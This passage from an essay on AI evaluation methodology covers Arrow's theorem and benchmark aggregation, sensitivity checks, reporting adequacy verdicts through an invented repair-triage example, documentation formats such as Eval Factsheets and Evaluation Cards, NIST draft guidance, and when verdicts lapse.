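- *Non-dictatorship:* no single group's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting breaks the consistency condition when there is a cycle. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied the theorem to benchmarks that combine rankings from several tasks, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. Many of these benchmarks rank models by *win rate*, or how often a model beats a random rival on a random task. Win rates always give a consistent ranking, but they break the independence condition.

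In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models are ranked on nine tasks. On four tasks the order from best to worst is 1, 2, 3. On three it is 2, 3, 1, and on two it is 3, 1, 2. Counting every comparison between two models on a task, models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each, and model 3 has seven. Then a fourth model is added, which model 2 beats on all nine tasks and model 1 beats on only six. Model 2 now leads model 1 by 19 wins to 16, although their results against each other have not changed.

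If a hospital compares systems by win rate, a vendor could likewise change which of two leading systems ranks first by entering a third that nobody would buy.

Arrow's theorem covers only rankings, so it doesn't apply to a benchmark that averages scores, but averaging assumes that points on different tasks are comparable. Zhang and Hardt therefore studied both kinds of benchmark. They measured *diversity*, meaning how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models, and *sensitivity*, meaning how much the overall ranking can shift after a change that should be irrelevant. To measure sensitivity, they added weaker models to benchmarks that use rankings. For benchmarks that use scores, they replaced some of the correct answers with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models on a task without changing their order.

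Zhang and Hardt found that more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive. Depending on how they measured movement in the rankings, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 or 0.77 for seven benchmarks that average scores, and 0.61 or 0.50 for eleven that combine rankings. They proved that Arrow's theorem applies to benchmarks, but they only observed the trade-off between diversity and stability, so a better design might still avoid it. They searched for the changes that would disturb each ranking the most, and adding an ordinary new model would usually disturb it less.

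The theorem doesn't apply to a yes-or-no decision about one system, because it needs at least three options. But such decisions can go wrong in another way, which Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). Suppose three judges agree that a system must be both correct enough and clear enough. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is correct enough but not clear enough, and the third thinks it is clear enough but not correct enough. A majority finds that it meets each criterion, yet two of the three would reject it. The hospital should decide before the vote whether the judges will vote on each criterion or on the final verdict.

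### Keeping the verdicts separate

An evaluator can also report each group's verdict separately. If both groups require a total score of 80, X is good enough for the experts but not for the lay users, and the reverse is true of Y. If both require only 75, Y is good enough for both groups, so their verdicts no longer conflict, although they still prefer different systems. A reader who saw only the averages, 76.5 and 79.5, could not tell which groups each system satisfies at either threshold.

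Fazelpour and Fleisher give several reasons to preserve disagreement, even on questions that have a right answer. People with different backgrounds notice different problems. People who expect objections look harder for evidence and explain themselves better. Disagreement is also evidence about how far to trust a result. If ten equally well-informed doctors split six to four over whether an explanation is safe, a hospital should be less confident in it than if all ten had approved it.

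Fazelpour and Fleisher don't think every minority opinion deserves the same attention, and they warn against treating membership of a group as expertise. They think people gain special insight into how a marginalised group is treated by working with others to reflect on that treatment and resist it. They suggest working with community leaders and advocacy groups, because just adding raters from the right demographic category may not bring that insight. Their argument supports recording people's reasons more than it supports giving every demographic group its own score, especially if the members of each group never talk to anyone else.

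Moondra and colleagues offer a more mathematical argument for separate verdicts. In their terms, a ranking covers a vote if it gives the losing model no more than a certain chance of winning. The best single ranking covered 21% of the Arena votes. For over 96% of the votes, at least one ranking in a set of five covered the vote. The five were chosen from 389 rankings for different languages and tasks.

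This is weak evidence that the voters fall into five groups, because a ranking with large gaps between the models, together with its exact reverse, would cover nearly every vote even if people had voted at random. The differences between language groups are a better reason for separate rankings, because users know which language they write in before they choose a model.

As with responsive evaluation, someone who receives conflicting verdicts still has to decide whether to deploy the system. But there are often several decisions to make. The hospital could give X to its doctors and Y to its patients, or let patients see X's explanations after a nurse has rewritten them. Two systems cost more to test and maintain than one, so using both makes sense only if the groups' needs differ enough.

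Sometimes one decision has to cover everyone, as when a hospital chooses software to prioritise all its emergency patients. Separate verdicts for each group then show who would lose and by how much. But they also let the decision-maker pick whichever rule for combining them favours the cheapest system. The hospital can prevent this by having people with a right to make that choice set the rule before the results arrive. The evaluator can then report each group's verdict and the combined result.

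### Which changes would reverse the verdict?

A *sensitivity check* shows how much a verdict depends on choices that could reasonably have been different. In the example, let *w* be the weight on correctness, so that clarity gets 1 − *w*:

$$X = 90w + 60(1-w) = 60 + 30w$$

$$Y = 75w + 85(1-w) = 85 - 10w$$

The two systems are equal when *w* is 0.625, and X is better above that. The experts' weight of 0.8 and the lay users' weight of 0.3 are well away from this point, so a small mistake in eliciting either weight wouldn't change which system that group prefers. Averaging the two groups is equivalent to using a single weight of 0.55, which is much closer to 0.625.

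| Rule | Choice | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Average the groups equally | Y | Experts count for more than 65% of the average, or X's clarity rises above 67 |
| Protect the worst-served group | Y | X's clarity rises above 71 |
| Require 80 on correctness | X | The minimum falls to 75 or Y's correctness rises to 80, so that both qualify and either of the other rules picks Y |

The hospital should repeat the calculation with each person's own weights, because a group's average can hide disagreement within it. If three of ten doctors give correctness a weight below 0.625, then "the experts prefer X" is true of only seven of them.

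The test questions are another source of doubt. When Gordienko and colleagues bootstrapped their test questions, the winner of a consistent ranking still beat every other model in 87% of the new test sets on average, but the complete ranking stayed the same in only 76%. A hospital can therefore be more confident about which system came first than about the order of all the systems.

The check can also show how improving a system could end the conflict. If Y gained five points on correctness, it would meet the experts' minimum and win by both of the other rules. X would need about 12 more points on clarity to win by all three. Although X needs the larger gain, it already gets more of the facts right, so rewriting its explanations in plainer language might be the easier improvement. The hospital could ask both vendors to attempt these improvements before it asks either group to compromise.

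## Reporting a judgement so that others can check and reuse it

The hospital now knows what it means by "System X is good enough", but a clinic in another city that hears only the verdict doesn't. Wallis's worry about data being used by people who didn't make it applies to verdicts too. The clinic can reuse the hospital's work only if the report shows that the verdict depends on a particular purpose, particular conditions and a particular party's standard, and identifies each of them.

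### A verdict in 120 words

Suppose a housing association buys RepairSort, an invented program that reads tenants' repair requests and moves emergencies, such as gas leaks and bare wires, to the top of the list. The association could report its verdict like this:

> RepairSort 2.1 is adequate for putting emergencies at the top of a repairs officer's list when tenants write in English and the officer reads the whole list the same day. The tenants' panel set the standard, because tenants suffer from delays. Two engineers wrote the criteria after grading 30 requests. All emergencies count equally. To pass, the program had to flag at least 85% of emergencies and at most 15% of routine requests. On last winter's requests, it flagged 184 of 200 emergencies (92%, plausibly 87–95%) and 96 of 800 routine requests (12%). One engineer dissented and wanted a pass mark of 95% for gas leaks, of which the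 program flagged 21 of 25 (84%). The verdict lapses on 1 December 2027, or sooner if the version, tenants, criteria or use change.

The vendor's headline is "RepairSort passes with 92%". A second association reads it and plans to save money by having an officer read the flagged requests at once and the rest on Fridays. If its tenants report 1,000 emergencies a year, the program will miss about 80 of them, any of which could wait a week. The panel accepted 85% because a missed emergency at the first association waits until the evening at most.

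The headline would also mislead the second association in other ways. Readers will probably assume that the program sorts 92% of requests correctly, but the actual share is 88.8%. If most of the second association's emergencies are gas leaks, the more relevant figure is 84%, and because that comes from only 25 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 94%. If a third of its tenants write in Polish, the association has no evidence of how well the program sorts their requests. El Filali and Bedar trace much of the confusion about benchmarks to people treating evaluations with different objectives as interchangeable, which is easy to do when a report gives only a percentage.

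With the full verdict, the second association could see that it needs either daily reading or a much higher pass mark. It could also save some work by applying the engineers' criteria to its own requests.

### What two recent formats record

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes a questionnaire of 27 questions that the makers of an evaluation fill in. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that gathers benchmark descriptions and published scores from other sources and shows them in a single format with 28 fields. Both formats mainly document tests, while the housing association's verdict is about using one system for one job. The table shows where each part of such a verdict would go.

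| What a reader needs | Eval Factsheets | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Development, selection, deployment or research | Goal, tasks, out-of-scope uses |
| Intended audience | Only through the purpose | A field of its own |
| Context of use | Types of input and output | Domains, languages, out-of-scope uses |
| Standard-setter, and why | No field | No field |
| Source of the criteria | Type of judge, source of correct answers | How people labelled the data |
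| Weights | Part of the scoring procedure | Method of calculating the score |
| Pass mark | No field | No field |
| Evidence | Data, procedure, checks on reliability | Data, settings, scores, uncertainty, who reported the result |
| Dissent | Agreement between judges | Agreement between labellers |
| Expiry | No field, though "known limitations" can mention old data | Whether the model or benchmark is active, deprecated or superseded |

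The purpose field in an Eval Factsheet is useful because Bordes and colleagues explain what each purpose requires, such as coverage of rare but serious failures for deployment. The factsheet for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, gives its purpose as research, so a company choosing a coding assistant can see that the test was designed to answer a different question. The list of out-of-scope uses in an Evaluation Card is similarly useful, and a buyer reusing another buyer's judgement should probably read it first.

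Neither format has a field for whose criteria a test applies. The closest field in an Eval Factsheet is the type of judge, which records who or what graded the outputs. For MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the judge is GPT-4, which according to the factsheet agrees with human preferences 80% of the time. The factsheet doesn't identify those humans or whoever decided what GPT-4 should look for. Evaluation Cards show whether a score comes from the model's developer or from someone independent. This helps readers spot a conflict of interest, but an independent laboratory can still apply the developer's standard.

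Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out the pass mark because, they explain, the criteria for an adequate score vary with the use and the jurisdiction. This is reasonable for a card with thousands of possible readers, and close to Jeffrey's advice to report the evidence and let others act on it. But the card has no place for buyers to record a verdict if they reach one.

### What happened when the researchers filled them in

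Bordes and colleagues completed factsheets for ImageNet, HumanEval and MT-Bench, and concluded that the same questions could describe three very different kinds of test. The factsheets include some useful warnings, such as that an estimated 5% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. But these are three of the best-known benchmarks, so the information was easy to find. Even so, the MT-Bench factsheet seems to contain a mistake. It lists 80 questions but describes the design as a continuous arena with periodic updates, which fits Chatbot Arena, another project by the group behind MT-Bench, much better.

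Reuel and colleagues' study was far larger, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the public record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on output length. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers had published none of the basic settings, and the outsiders had published an average of 17% of them.

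These settings may explain some large disagreements. Published scores for one model, QwQ-32B, on the benchmark MMLU-Pro range from 12% to 76%. In 94 of the 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than five points on a 100-point scale. Some of these conflicts may not be real, because the software that matches different names for the same benchmark was right only 77% of the time in a check. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually have no second score to compare.

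In the paper, the median benchmark had three of its 28 fields filled in (10.7%). This mostly reflects missing descriptions in the database that supplies most of the fields, and is weak evidence of how well the benchmarks' makers documented their work. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in that database. Among the benchmarks with scores for GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete, and the rest were 11% complete.

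Nobody had filled in the field for whether a model or benchmark is still current, so readers can't yet use it to find out whether a result is out of date. This isn't surprising, because the field is new and depends on voluntary disclosure.

### Official guidance on stating objectives

On 30 January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2), a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. The draft describes its practices as voluntary and preliminary, and NIST invited comments until 31 March. As of December, there appears to be no final version. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends that evaluators begin by documenting what they want to measure and how people will use the results. They should also record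 whether a benchmark measures their target directly or is only a proxy for it.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, built on the draft. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) requires evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test, and to refer to it in their report. The document doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so an evaluator could follow it closely and still publish a score without giving a pass mark or saying who set the standard.

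The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) used NIST's draft guidance to test language models that recommend homes to buyers for signs that they steer people by race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed, reports that the highest-stakes decisions came at the start, in defining what to measure and why. A team that doesn't list discrimination among its objectives can miss it even if it carries out every later step perfectly.

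Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that evaluators make clear whether a claim is about helping a person or replacing one, which is the difference between the two housing associations. An accuracy of 90% may be enough to help a person but not to replace one.

Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), at NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, have come closest to asking evaluators to say who set the standard. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, they observe that published research often does not openly explain an evaluation's purpose. Their worksheet has spaces for the use case, the sector, direct and indirect users, intended outcomes, good and bad impacts, and metrics. They also suggest that evaluators discuss their "positionality", a term from qualitative research for the perspective someone starts from. For example, an evaluator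 would state whether the work began from risks or benefits, and from the needs of individuals or of an organisation. This would not identify who set the pass mark, but the second housing association could learn from it whose problem the test was meant to solve.

### When a verdict lapses

A verdict lapses when its evidence no longer covers the way people use the system. The system may still be adequate, but somebody has to check. The work required depends on what has changed.

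| Change | Example | Who should watch for it | What to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | The vendor replaces the model inside RepairSort | The vendor, with a contractual duty to give notice | Run the saved requests again |
| New users or circumstances | Tenants start writing in Polish, or officers stop reading the whole list | The repairs manager | Test on new requests and observe the officers |
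| Changed criteria | The panel decides that mould in a child's bedroom is an emergency | The tenants' panel | Regrade the saved results |
| Use outside the purpose | Staff use the flags to decide which repairs to refuse | Officers, and an auditor who samples the logs | Start a new evaluation |

Buyers have reason to test each new version, even though newer models are usually better. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025 and found that accuracy rose steadily while reliability, which includes giving the same result on repeated attempts, barely improved. Some newer models could be more accurate than their predecessors but less consistent. The models tested are now a year or more old, but the reason for testing again still applies.

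For this check, the association needs to have kept the result for every request, because the total score can rise even when the program gets worse at one kind of emergency. Suppose version 2.2 flags 186 of the 200 emergencies, two more than before. It flags 11 that the old version missed, but no longer flags nine others. If five of those nine are gas leaks and none of the 11 are, the program now flags only 16 of the 25 gas leaks, down from 21.

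Changed criteria are the easiest condition to overlook because nobody announces the change, so the panel should regrade a few old requests each year. If a language model does the grading, its vendor may withdraw it, a risk NFHA discovered in its housing test. The association should keep a set of requests graded by people to check a replacement grader before relying on it.

One named employee should collect all these warnings, and the fixed date in the verdict is a backup in case everybody forgets. The association should also keep the current verdict and its status on a public page, because other buyers who relied on it won't otherwise find out that it has lapsed.

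### Do such reports change decisions?

Many people who have worked with compliance forms will expect this one to become a formality. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) draws on a career in technology risk to describe organisations that become very good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. Marks was writing about a second NIST draft, from August, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which has organisations build each assessment from their own objectives instead of a standard list of tests. Marks expects pressure to turn even this framework into a checklist.

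Reuel and colleagues share some of this worry. They warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a complete card as proof of a good evaluation, although completeness measures only the documentation. For this reason they give no grades or pass marks, but they accept that they can't fully prevent the misreading. They also note that forms filled in by hand have never been widely adopted, so their system extracts most of its information automatically. It can't extract who set the standard or what the pass mark was if nobody has published that information.

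There is little evidence that reports change decisions. Reuel and colleagues interviewed no more than 12 people, found through their own networks. The feedback was generally positive, and the policy head of a nonprofit said the cards saved a huge amount of time. Nobody measured whether anyone chose a different model as a result. Bordes and colleagues also offer no evidence about readers' decisions.

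Evidence from outside AI is mixed. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that after Los Angeles restaurants had to display hygiene grades, inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. Daniel Ho and colleagues later argued that illness fell because a salmonella outbreak had ended. Even if the grades did work, they were single letters that customers saw in the window while deciding where to eat, and a 27-question form in an appendix is neither as short nor as visible when people are making a decision.

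This is a good argument for giving the buyer a short verdict before the contract arrives, but a weaker one against writing down the purpose and the standard, because a short verdict without them would have misled the second housing association. Patton's finding about federal health evaluations also suggests that a report needs a particular reader who cares about the result. Marks proposes four questions for that reader: what the evaluators were trying to learn, why they chose those measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what they didn't test.

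An organisation can check whether its reports have become a formality by having the decision-maker write down, before each evaluation, what they would do without it, and afterwards record what they did. If the two never differ, the reports aren't changing its decisions. A long run of approvals is also suspicious. If one product in ten deserved to fail, a careful evaluator would approve 40 in a row only about 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015). Governments could do this on a larger scale. NIST has agreed to support AI evaluation in federal purchasing through the General Services Administration, and that purchasing would be a good place to count how often a report changed what an agency bought.
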